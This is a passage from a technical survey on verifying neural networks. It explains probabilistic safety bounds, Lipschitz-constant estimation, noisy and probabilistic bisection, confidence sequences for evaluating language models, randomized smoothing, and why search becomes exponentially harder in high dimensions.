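| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

All nine intervals contain the exact value. Ten seconds are enough to rule out a failure rate of 5%, but the intervals narrow slowly after that. For network 4,3, increasing the running time from one minute to one hour shrinks the width only from 1.65 to 0.63 percentage points.

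Earlier programs with the same kind of guarantee were much slower. One of them, SpaceScanner, bounds the probability of each of a collision-avoidance network's five possible outputs when two of the inputs vary slightly. It took 33 minutes per problem on average, while ProbabilityBounds took 21 seconds on weaker hardware. The comparison isn't exact because Boetius and colleagues had to draw their own reference inputs at random.

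The other comparison, with FairSquare, concerns fairness. A common requirement is that a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Bounds on the two probabilities give bounds on their ratio. If the first probability lies between 0.42 and 0.46 and the second between 0.48 and 0.50, the ratio is at least $0.42/0.50=0.84$, so the requirement holds. If 0.8 lies between the bounds on the ratio, the program refines both intervals and checks again. On the problems that both programs solved, the median time was 4 seconds for the new method and 44 for FairSquare. The new method also solved four problems on which FairSquare exceeded the 15-minute limit. These networks were tiny, with two or three inputs and at most two hidden units.

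To find the limits of their method, Boetius and colleagues built a harder fairness benchmark from US census data. The networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from between one and eight inputs, such as sex, age and education. All inputs are discrete, so one could run the network on every combination, but the number of combinations grows from 2 with one input to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Trying every combination was faster for up to three inputs, and their method was faster beyond that. Their method solved seven of the eight problems in under 30 minutes each, but took more than an hour on the problem with eight inputs.

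On this benchmark, with four inputs, networks with up to 10,000 hidden units took about as long to analyze as one with ten. Boetius and colleagues note that the larger networks performed no better on this task, so their decision boundaries may have been as simple as the small network's. The result may not carry over to tasks that need a large network.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) choose the cuts more carefully in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They run the network on sample points, fit a decision tree that separates safe points from unsafe ones, and use the tree's cuts to form the boxes. CROWN still has to prove each box safe or unsafe, so a badly fitted tree slows the method but cannot make the interval wrong. On nine collision-avoidance networks with normally distributed inputs, the intervals were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage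 points wide after at most six and a half minutes. A simple version of branch and bound that always halves the longest side did not meet the stopping rule on any of the nine networks within two hours.

The results were weaker on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs. The four intervals had widths of 0.08, 0.23, 0.27 and 0.65, and the widest barely constrains the safety probability. The intervals were wide partly because Li and colleagues stopped splitting boxes with a probability below 0.001, and many small undecided boxes can add up to a large total probability.

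For networks with many inputs, *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on ReLUs instead. Wang and Tsiotras tested whether a network stays correct with probability at least 95% under small random noise, allowing 120 seconds per problem. On the five-input collision-avoidance networks, the method of Boetius and colleagues solved 92% of the problems, and the better of the two BaB-prob versions solved 48%. On image networks with 3,072 inputs and 100 classes, the method of Boetius and colleagues solved 7%, and the better BaB-prob version solved 57%. But fixing ReLUs as on or off produces regions that aren't boxes, and their probabilities are hard to compute. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate them from random samples, so their results are confidence bounds rather than certified ones.

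### The distribution is an assumption

A certified interval for a failure probability holds only for the input distribution used to compute it. Suppose that in the two-input example, $x_1$ is positive 90% of the time instead of 50%, and the inputs are otherwise uniform. The proofs about the boxes remain correct, but each box on the right is now 1.8 times as probable. The failure probability rises from 24% to 43%, far outside the interval $[0.172, 0.297]$ that we computed for the uniform distribution.

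Further splitting would never reveal this error. The distributions in these experiments were also chosen partly for convenience. Aircraft do not meet at uniformly random distances and speeds, so 1.43% is the share of an input region on which a network breaks the rule, not the share of real encounters. For the income benchmark, Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to the data, which is more realistic but still a model. If part of the population is missing from the data, the bound doesn't cover it.

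*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) assumes less by using probability boxes, which specify a range of possible distributions instead of a single one. An earlier method of this kind gives guaranteed but conservative bounds for ReLU networks. Some extra width is unavoidable because the interval has to cover the failure probability under every distribution in the range.

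### The Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of input change:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

We use Euclidean distance here. If $f$ is the margin and $U$ is a proved upper bound on $L$, then $f(x_0)/U$ is a certified radius. CLEVER used only an estimate in place of $U$.

Dividing the change in the network's output between any two inputs by the distance between them gives a lower bound on $L$. The standard upper bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. It holds because a matrix's norm is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, and a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give this proof step by step and check it by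 computer.

For the two-input network, each of the two layers has norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms is 2. This equals the true Lipschitz constant, so the product certifies the full radius of 0.6. In general, the product rarely matches the true constant this closely.

### The norm of one layer

The product is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if none of its norms are underestimated, but power iteration, the usual way to compute them, gives underestimates. It starts with a random vector of length 1, multiplies it by the matrix and then by the transposed matrix, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix lengthens most, and the estimate is the factor by which the matrix lengthens the current vector. Since the norm is the largest such factor over all vectors, the estimate can approach it only from below.

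Gram iteration approaches it from above. The norm of a matrix $G$ is the largest of its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, the factors by which it stretches along certain perpendicular directions. The square root of the sum of all squared entries of $G$ equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$, which is at least $\sigma_1$ and easy to compute. Replacing $G$ by $G^\top G$ squares every singular value. After $k$ such replacements, the same calculation followed by the matching root gives

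$$\left(\sigma_1^{\,2^{k+1}}+\sigma_2^{\,2^{k+1}}+\dots\right)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

This is still at least $\sigma_1$, and it falls towards $\sigma_1$ because the largest term soon becomes much larger than the others. For a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.9, and a starting vector halfway between the two directions, the two methods give these values.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
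| 0 | 0.951 | 1.345 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 1.134 |
| 2 | 0.971 | 1.046 |
| 3 | 0.979 | 1.011 |
| 4 | 0.985 | 1.001 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 1.00002 |

The lower and upper bounds bracket the true norm of 1, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.39 to 0.01 in five rounds. Power iteration is adequate for computing the lower bound, but a certificate needs the upper bound.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries. Gram iteration always converged to numerical precision in under 15 rounds, while power iteration needed up to 5,000 and stayed below the true norm throughout. On one layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, a method that relies on power iteration returned 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05. If that layer were a whole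 network with a margin of 1, this underestimate would extend the certified radius from 0.488 to 0.493 without proof that the certificate holds in the added range.

Overestimates for individual layers multiply too. Delattre and colleagues computed the product bound for whole image classifiers and divided it by a reference value from a long power iteration. With Gram iteration, the ratio was 1.14 for VGG16 and 1.92 for ResNet152, which has 152 layers. A faster formula with a guaranteed bound for each layer gave ratios of about five billion and $3\times10^{96}$. Their version of Gram iteration for convolutional layers assumes that images wrap around at the edges, but most networks pad them with zeros, so the guarantee doesn't transfer automatically. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration for ordinary layers in their certifier because it is sound.

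### How loose the product is

Even when the layer norms are exact, their product can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. A network with one input and two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both layers have norm $\sqrt2$, so the product gives an upper bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. Evaluating the network at 1 and 2 gives a slope of 1, which is a lower bound, so the guaranteed interval is $[1,2]$. The upper bound is too high because the product allows for both ReLUs being active at once, which never happens in this network.

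We can get a better upper bound by considering both layers together. When the input of a ReLU changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta y$ between 0 and $\Delta z$, so $\Delta y\,(\Delta z-\Delta y)\ge 0$. Here the inputs of the two ReLUs change by $\Delta x$ and $-\Delta x$. Let their outputs change by $a$ and $b$, so that the network's output changes by $a+b$. Adding twice each of the two nonnegative products gives

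$$(a+b)^2\;\le\;(a+b)^2+2a(\Delta x-a)+2b(-\Delta x-b)\;=\;\Delta x^2-(\Delta x-a+b)^2\;\le\;\Delta x^2.$$

The output therefore never changes by more than the input does. The upper end drops to 1, and the bracket closes.

Fazlyab and colleagues' 2019 method, LipSDP, automates this argument. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, it describes each activation function by such inequalities and minimises the bound with a semidefinite program. The program optimises the weight on each inequality, which was 2 for both in our example. The original version allowed more general combinations, but later work found counterexamples to them. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids these combinations by using a single weight for each unit, as we did.

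The difference grows quickly with depth. Ten copies of the absolute-value network in a row still compute $|x|$, but the product of the norms is $2^{10}=1{,}024$. With a margin of 1, this product certifies a radius of only about 0.001, while the true Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of 1.

Semidefinite programs take a lot of computation for large networks, so several newer methods accept somewhat looser bounds to run faster. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), *ECLipsE* processes the network layer by layer, so its memory use doesn't grow with depth. A faster version directly constructs a valid but usually suboptimal solution for each layer instead of solving a semidefinite program. In tests on small random networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) found that LipSDP and two related methods gave the tightest bounds, while the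 ECLipsE family scaled better and remained competitive.

That comparison divides each bound by the product of the layer norms, which shows how much a method improves on the product but not how far its bound still is from the true constant. Finding the constant exactly is NP-hard, and the exact methods that *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) lists, including branch and bound, take exponential time. For a large network, a more practical check is to search for steep slopes and report the steepest one found next to the upper bound. If the two are 1 and 1,024, a better upper bound might increase the certified radius by a factor of up to 1,024, but if they are 1 and 1.1, it could increase the radius by at most 10%.

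## Bisection with sampled and noisy answers

All the bounds so far came from analysing a network's weights. Often, though, a tester can only run the network, because its owner keeps the weights private or it is too large for any verifier. Each step of the search then relies on a statistical test, which can be wrong.

Samples can't prove that a region is safe, so a search that relies on them can't establish the robustness radius. A tester can still look for the point where a success rate crosses a cut-off, such as the noise level at which a classifier's accuracy falls to 90%. At each midpoint, the tester adds that much noise to fresh images, runs the classifier on them and compares its accuracy with 90%.

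The search still needs a monotone test, but here monotonicity is an assumption, and it can fail for a single input. The input $x=0.15$ is in the middle of an interval where the one-input network from the first section fails. With almost no noise the network is always wrong there, but with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.2 it is right 80% of the time. More noise plausibly means more errors over a whole dataset, but we cannot prove this from the search.

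### Ten answers at 95% each

Suppose a bisection search uses ten answers, each right with probability 95%, independently of the others. All ten are right with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. In the other 40% or so of searches, the final bracket can exclude the target.

The simplest repair is to take more samples at each step. The chance that at least one answer is wrong is at most the sum of the individual error chances, so a total error of 5% over ten steps allows 0.5% per step. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its expected value by $d$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nd^2}$, and the same holds for falling short. If the true success rate differs from the cut-off by 0.1, the test needs

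$$n=\frac{\ln(1/0.005)}{2\cdot 0.1^2}\approx 265$$

samples, or 2,650 for the whole search.

This number grows as the inverse square of the difference, and is about 26,500 at a difference of 0.01. Suppose the success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at $t=0$ to zero at $t=1$. At step $k$ the midpoint is at most $2^{-k}$ from the crossing, so the difference is also at most $2^{-k}$. The first step then takes at least 11 samples and the tenth at least 2.8 million. At these minimums, the tenth step takes three times as many samples as the first nine combined.

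Testers don't know the difference in advance, so they often fix a tolerance instead. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 265 samples per step, the test is reliable wherever the success rate is more than 0.1 from the cut-off. Within that distance, it may return either answer. The final bracket can therefore miss the crossing, but with probability at least 95%, the range of success rates between its two ends comes within 0.1 of the cut-off. The bracket can still be far from the crossing if the rate changes slowly with $t$, because the guarantee applies only to the rate.

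### Noisy binary search

*Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) studies this problem with a row of $n$ coins whose unknown chances of heads never decrease from left to right. The task is to find two neighbouring coins whose chances enclose a value within $\varepsilon$ of a given target. Binary search with repeated flips at each comparison takes on the order of $\log n\,\log\log n/\varepsilon^2$ flips, where the $\log\log n$ factor comes from making every comparison reliable enough.

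Their algorithms remove that factor by tolerating wrong answers. One keeps a weight for each gap between coins and raises or lowers the weights after every flip. The other is a binary search that can return to an earlier comparison and retry it when later flips contradict it. Both find a suitable pair with probability at least 3/4 after on the order of $\log n/\varepsilon^2$ flips, and no algorithm can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes that the flips are independent and the coins are in the right order, but it doesn't require knowing the individual error rates.

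The constant factor matters a great deal. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimated that the better of the two algorithms beats plain repetition only when $n$ exceeds about $10^{10^{11}}$. A search to a thousandth of the interval has $n$ of about a thousand, so plain repetition is a better choice than that algorithm there.

There is room for a better algorithm, though. An answer that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.029 bits of information, and singling out one of 1,024 candidates takes ten bits. If every answer were this reliable, a search would need about 344 answers, or slightly fewer if it may sometimes fail, while repetition takes 2,650. Gretta and Price get close to the minimum for very large $n$. Their method uses most of its flips for a Bayesian search of the kind described below, which narrows the candidates to a short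 list, and then runs a less efficient search on that list. In their experiments with $\varepsilon=0.1$, it used fewer samples than repetition from $n=1{,}000$ upwards, and 2.3 times fewer at $n=10^9$.

### Probabilistic bisection

Horstein devised the Bayesian search in 1963 for communicating over a noisy line with feedback, according to *Causal Posterior Matching and its Applications* (2020). It is now called probabilistic bisection. The method keeps a probability distribution over the target's position, usually starting with a uniform one, instead of a bracket. It queries the median, the point with half the probability on each side. If answers are right with probability $p$, it multiplies the density on the side the answer indicates by $2p$ and the density on the other side by $2(1-p)$, then queries the new median.

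The table follows an example from Waeber and colleagues in which $p=0.65$, next to ordinary bisection with the same answers.

| Query | Probabilistic bisection tests | Ordinary bisection tests | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | target is lower |
| 2 | 0.385 | 0.25 | target is lower |
| 3 | 0.296 | 0.125 | target is higher |
| 4 | 0.364 | 0.1875 | |

After the first answer, the density is 1.3 below 0.5 and 0.7 above it, so the median moves to $0.5/1.3\approx0.385$. The upper half keeps 35% of the probability, and later answers can raise that share again if the first was wrong, whereas ordinary bisection would have discarded that half.

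In another run shown by Waeber and colleagues, the first two answers were wrong and moved the median up to 0.704. After ten answers the median was back at 0.397, after twenty it had overshot to 0.200, and after 150 it was at 0.373, close to where it had been for some time. An answer that is right 65% of the time gives about 0.066 bits, so locating the target to about a thousandth should take around 150 answers.

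People used the method for decades with little theory on how fast it converges. Waeber and colleagues proved in 2013 that the expected distance between the median and the target shrinks exponentially with the number of answers. Their proof assumes that $p$ is known and is the same at every point. This assumption fails for a sampled success rate near the crossing, where a single sample is hardly better than a coin flip.

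Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, dropped the assumption by repeating the question at each point until the answer is reliable enough. The program keeps a score, adding 1 for every sample that points right and subtracting 1 for every sample that points left. It stops after $m$ samples if the score is at least

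$$\sqrt{2m\,\big(\ln(m+1)-\ln\gamma\big)}$$

away from zero, and takes the score's sign as the answer. This answer is wrong with probability at most $\gamma/2$, however close the point is to the crossing. With $\gamma=0.1$, the average score reaches the boundary after about 420 samples if each sample is right 60% of the time, and after about 67,000 if each is right 51% of the time. Exactly at the crossing the test might never stop.

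Frazier and colleagues proved that the median still converges exponentially in the number of *points* tested. In the total number $T$ of samples, the error of their estimate shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt T$, so each additional decimal digit requires somewhat more than a hundred times as many samples. Stochastic approximation, the standard alternative, moves its estimate by a shrinking amount after each noisy measurement. It reaches $1/\sqrt T$, but it is sensitive to how those amounts are chosen. If the success rate jumps at the crossing, each test needs few samples even near the crossing, and probabilistic bisection converges exponentially in $T$ as well.

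*Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) instead estimates the error rate at each point from a batch of answers there. The resulting distribution of the target is only a substitute for the true one, because the estimated error rates can be wrong.

The distribution can also yield an interval. Waeber and colleagues take the smallest interval that covers every point where the density is above a certain level. After any number of tests fixed in advance, this interval contains the target with at least the stated probability. The guarantee does not cover someone who watches the interval and stops testing when it looks convenient.

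### Intervals that remain valid while you watch

Medical statisticians have long known this problem from clinical trials. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates how often a test with a 5% error rate finds a difference between two identical treatments if researchers repeat it as patients come in. With two looks at the data, the chance of at least one false finding is 8%. It rises to 14% with five looks, 19% with ten, 37% with a hundred, 53% with a thousand and 100% with unlimited looks.

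A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a sequence of intervals $C_1,C_2,\dots$, one for each sample size, with

$$P(\theta\in C_n\ \text{for all } n\ge 1)\;\ge\;1-\delta,$$

where $\theta$ is the unknown number. With $\delta=0.05$, there is a 95% chance that *no* interval in the whole infinite sequence misses $\theta$. The tester can therefore check after every sample and stop for any reason.

The simplest construction divides the allowed error among all sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses it to test causal explanations of what happens inside a network. Sample size $n$ gets the share $\delta_n=6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the interval

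$$\hat\theta_n\pm\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

around the sample average $\hat\theta_n$. It is wasteful, because intervals at neighbouring sample sizes use nearly the same data and tend to be wrong together. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derived narrower ones. For values between 0 and 1, one of their formulas becomes

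$$\hat\theta_n\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The table compares half-widths at 95% confidence.

| Samples | Hoeffding, valid at one preset size | Simple confidence sequence | Howard and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.259 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.034 | 0.021 |

So the narrower sequence is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary Hoeffding interval. The difference can be larger on real data. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports ordinary upper bounds of 6.6% and 7.4% on two rates measured in tests of software that runs AI agents. The corresponding bounds that hold at every sample size were 19.2% and 21.4%.

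The intervals in a confidence sequence may not be nested, because the sample average moves up and down. But if all of them contain $\theta$, so does their intersection. The tester can therefore keep only the intersection of the intervals so far, which gives nested intervals with the same 95% guarantee. These close in on $\theta$ much as bisection's brackets do, although their width shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

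The intersection can become empty, and Howard and colleagues point out that this is particularly likely if $\theta$ drifts, as it could if a company updates a hosted model during an evaluation. In that case the tester should use the separate intervals instead of the intersection. An empty intersection at least warns the tester of a problem, whereas ordinary bisection never gives a warning after a wrong answer.

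Confidence sequences also work with the two-ended search from the section on undecided verifiers. At each midpoint, the tester samples until the interval for the success rate lies above or below the cut-off. Until then the result is "unknown" and neither end moves. With $\delta=0.005$ at each of ten points, the final bracket contains the crossing with probability at least 95%, whenever the search stops. If the success rate differs from the cut-off by 0.1, detecting the difference with Howard and colleagues' formula takes about 540 samples, roughly twice the 265 above. But the tester no longer has to guess the difference beforehand, and a difference of 0.2 takes about 130 samples.

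### Evaluating language models

A language model's accuracy on a benchmark is an average over questions. Evaluators usually estimate it by sampling, because nobody can compute the last section's proved probability intervals for a model of this size. Running thousands of questions can take a lot of time and money, so evaluators want to stop early, but with ordinary intervals this leads to the same errors as in clinical trials. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) simulated comparisons between equally good systems, checking an ordinary 95% interval after each batch and stopping once it favoured one system. This produced a false winner in 16.4% of 10,000 simulations, against 2.5% for a single planned check. An interval valid at every sample size produced no false winners, which suggests that it was wider than necessary.

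Newer methods get narrower intervals by imagining a gambler who bets against each candidate value of the accuracy. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every question, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If the candidate is correct, the gambler can't expect to gain, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever holding $1/\delta$ units is at most $\delta$. The method rejects every candidate against which the gambler has reached $1/\delta$ units, and the remaining candidates form the confidence sequence.

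Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to speed this up by using older models' results to predict which questions the new model would get right, then picking the most informative ones. Bad predictions leave the interval valid but make it shrink more slowly. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better than the adaptive rules. One reason is that a rule that rarely picks certain questions must give their results a large weight, which forces the gambler to bet small.

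*CELEUS* (2026) reports larger gains from a similar combination. The method fills in the unmarked questions with predicted scores, corrects the total with each newly marked question, and favours marking questions where it expects the prediction to be wrong. It reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer marked questions than the methods it was compared with. This reduces the marking done by human judges, for example, but the model still has to answer every question in the pool beforehand, so the method saves much less if running the model is the main expense.

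A narrow interval for the accuracy on a given set of questions can also mislead if those questions are a sample. *CELEUS* adds a margin for this. With a 2.5% error allowance, the margin is 4.7 percentage points on either side for a pool of 1,000 questions and 1.5 points for 10,000. Marking more questions from the same pool can't reduce it. The margin is valid only if the pool is a random sample of the questions that matter, which is doubtful for most benchmarks.

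Leaderboards involve many comparisons at once. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked ordinary 95% rank intervals 200 times as results came in. At least one interval was wrong at some point in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the method.

Their own method uses bets on pairs of models. Suppose the gambler stakes a quarter of the money on model A beating model B on each question. The money grows by 25% if only A is right, shrinks by 25% if only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A wins 60% of the questions where the two differ, the gambler typically reaches 20 units, enough for 95% confidence, after about 160 such questions. With six models there are 30 ordered pairs, and a simple correction raises the threshold to 600 units, which takes about 340 such questions.

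Khosravi and Huo improve on this by testing whole rankings and rejecting those that the bets contradict. Some combinations of errors can't occur in any ranking (A can't be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A), so the method doesn't need to allow for them. It can also stop running a model once, for example, its place in the top three is settled. The evaluator must fix the list of models in advance and, on a fixed benchmark, ask the questions in random order. The guarantee would not hold if the questions were in a fixed order that began with the easy ones.

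All these intervals are for averages. Failures too rare to appear in a sample require the other methods discussed later.

### A robustness radius from samples

Sampling can also produce a robustness radius for a modified classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) does this with a smoothed classifier, which repeatedly adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every component of the input and returns the class that the original network chooses most often.

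Suppose the original network chooses class A with probability at least $p$ under this noise, where $p$ is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then returns A for every input closer than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in Euclidean distance. Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1. To see why, imagine the worst case. Among all networks that choose A with probability $p$, the one whose probability falls fastest as the input moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. A move of length $r$ lowers its probability to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which is above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$. Any other network does at least as well.

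The formula rises with $p$, so a lower bound on $p$ gives a lower bound on the radius without a search over sizes. A tester can get that bound by running the network on noisy copies of the input. If the network outputs A for all of 1,000 copies, then with 95% confidence $p$ is at least 99.7% and the radius is at least $2.75\sigma$. If it outputs A for all of 100,000 copies, the lower bound on the radius rises only to $4.01\sigma$. Researchers usually call such a radius certified, but in the terms used here it is a confidence bound, because an unlucky sample can make it too large.

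The radius applies only to the smoothed classifier. The one-input network is right at $x=0.3$ but fails at 0.2, only 0.1 away. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 around 0.3, the network is right 82.7% of the time, because the failing stretch between 0.1 and 0.2 is short. The formula then gives a radius of about 0.19 for the smoothed classifier, nearly twice the distance at which the original network fails. If a tester draws 1,000 noisy copies and the network classifies 827 correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 78.8% for $p$ and a radius of about 0.16.

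Both results are correct, because at $x=0.15$ the original network returns B while the smoothed classifier returns A. A company that measures the smoothed classifier's radius but deploys the original network gets no protection from that radius. If it deploys the smoothed classifier, it must run the network on many noisy copies of the input for every prediction. Each prediction also has a small chance of error, because the program can only estimate which class is most frequent.

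## Why halving does not carry over to many dimensions

Each search so far was for a single number. A point on a line has a lower side and an upper side, so one answer at the midpoint discards half of the bracket. But dividing a square takes a line, and dividing a cube takes a plane, and an answer at one point usually doesn't determine which part to keep.

Halving every side of a box once produces two pieces in one dimension, four in two, and $2^d$ in $d$ dimensions. For a digit image with 784 pixels, this produces $2^{784}$ boxes, or about $10^{236}$, and each is still half as wide as the original in every pixel.

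The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions when each answer rules out only a small neighbourhood of the tested point, because the search then has to visit every neighbourhood. If each answer instead determined which half of the box to keep, we could cut one side at a time, and halving each of the 784 sides ten times would take only 7,840 questions.

### The hidden bump

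Suppose a program has to maximise a function $f$ on the unit cube, where every input runs from 0 to 1. It can run $f$ at any points it chooses, but all it knows beforehand is a Lipschitz bound,

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le L\,\max_j|x_j-x'_j|.$$

In the worst case, the program needs on the order of $(L/2e)^d$ runs to guarantee finding a point whose value is within $e$ of the maximum.

The proof constructs a function with a bump that the program's runs miss. Suppose every run returns zero. Divide the unit cube into about $(L/2e)^d$ small cubes with sides just over $2e/L$. If the program makes fewer runs than there are small cubes, counting the point it finally returns as one more run, some small cube contains none of its points. Consider a function that is zero outside that small cube and rises towards the cube's centre with slope $L$. The centre is just over $e/L$ from the sides, so the bump is just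 over $e$ high. The program would get the same zeros from this function and give the same answer, which would miss the maximum by more than $e$. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) proves its lower bound with the same kind of function, one that differs from zero only inside a single hypercube.

A plain grid comes close to this bound. Every point of a cube with side $2e/L$ is within $e/L$ of the centre, so the largest value at the centres is within $e$ of the maximum. If $L/2e$ is 10, the grid has 10 points for one input, 100,000 for the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, and $10^{784}$ for a digit image. Halving the tolerance $e$ multiplies the number of points by $2^d$.

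Even with one input, finding the maximum of $f$ to within a tolerance $e$ takes $L/2e$ evaluations. Halving the tolerance doubles that number, whereas bisection needs only one more step. Bisection requires each evaluation to show which side the answer is on, and the value of $f$ at a point doesn't show whether the maximum is to the left or to the right.

The same counting applies to a tester who can run a network but can't see its weights. If the margin is 1 at every tested input and can change by at most 10 per unit, each run rules out failures in a cube with sides of 0.2. Covering the whole unit cube then takes $5^d$ runs for $d$ inputs, or 3,125 for five inputs and about $10^{548}$ for 784. This bound doesn't apply to a verifier, which can use the weights to rule out bumps in large regions at once, but the NP-completeness result still does.

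Smoothness reduces the number of runs needed, but not by enough when there are many inputs. *Constrained, Global Optimization of Functions with Lipschitz Continuous Gradients* (2020) restates a known lower bound for functions whose slope also changes at a limited rate, when the program can use the slope at each point as well as the value. The exponent drops from $d$ to $d/2$, so a tolerance a hundred times smaller takes $10^d$ times as many runs instead of $100^d$. This saving is useful for five inputs, but with 784 the increase is still far too large to be practical.

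### When a slope shows which half to keep

For convex functions, each answer does have a direction. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph, as in a bowl. If $g$ is the slope of such a function at a tested point $c$, then

$$f(x)\;\ge\;f(c)+g\cdot(x-c)$$

for every $x$. Wherever $g\cdot(x-c)$ is positive, $f$ is higher than at $c$, so the minimum cannot be there. One run, with its slope, discards everything on one side of a flat cut through $c$.

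The best place to cut the remaining region is near the middle, and its centre of gravity is a safe choice. Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at most about 63% of the volume on either side, whatever the number of dimensions. On a line, the centre of gravity is the midpoint, so each side has 50% of the length. In a triangle, the larger piece can have 5/9 of the area.

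This is enough for a practical step count. Suppose we want to get within a thousandth of the function's range from its minimum. If we shrink the starting region towards the minimum by a factor of 1,000, the smaller copy has $1000^{-d}$ of the original volume, and because $f$ is convex, all its values there are good enough. Once the remaining region is smaller than this copy, some cut must have removed part of the copy. The point where the program made that cut has a value no higher than the points it removed, so it is good enough too. If 63% of the region remains after each cut, this takes about 15 cuts per dimension, or 11,800 for 784 dimensions, compared with 7,840 if every cut were an exact halving. In many dimensions the exact centre of gravity is very hard to compute, so practical methods cut near it or use another kind of centre.

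Without slopes, the search takes longer but is still far from exponential. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that a deterministic method that uses only exact function values needs a number of evaluations that grows almost as the square of the dimension $d$. This holds even when the function is just the largest of $d/2$ linear functions.

The search for a counterexample is not a convex problem, even for the two-input network with margin $1.2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. That network fails at $(0,1.2)$ and $(0,-1.2)$ but is correct at $(0,0)$, halfway between them. A cut that keeps one of these failures can discard the other, and the slope at a single point is not enough to determine which is closer. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and the problem is convex, so branch and bound on units can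 solve its final subproblems exactly.

### Two corners of a box

A network that is monotone in every input also avoids the exponential growth in computation, at least for bounding its output. Suppose a bank's network computes a credit score that never falls when income or savings rise. If income and savings each lie between two limits, the score is lowest when both are at their lower limits and highest when both are at their upper limits. In general, if $f$ never decreases in any input, its exact range over a box with lower corner $l$ and upper corner $u$ is from $f(l)$ to $f(u)$. We only need to run the network twice to find this range, although the box has $2^d$ corners. If the score falls with some input, such as debt, we swap the two limits for that input.

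One way to build such a network is to allow no negative weights between its layers. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so without negative weights, raising an input can never lower the output. Interval arithmetic is also exact on these networks, because every part of the network reaches its lowest value at the same corner. It was too pessimistic on the two-input network because increasing $x_2$ raised one ReLU and lowered the other.

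If the margin is monotone in this way, finding the robustness radius takes hardly any computation. The lowest margin for changes of size $e$ occurs where every input falls by $e$, so each bisection step needs one run of the network, and ten runs narrow the bracket around the radius to about a thousandth of its original width. But the margin is a difference of scores, and the difference of two increasing functions need not increase. The designer has to make the margin monotone, which is reasonable only when every input should push the decision in a known direction, so it doesn't suit photographs, whose pixels have no such direction.

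### When the threshold is a surface

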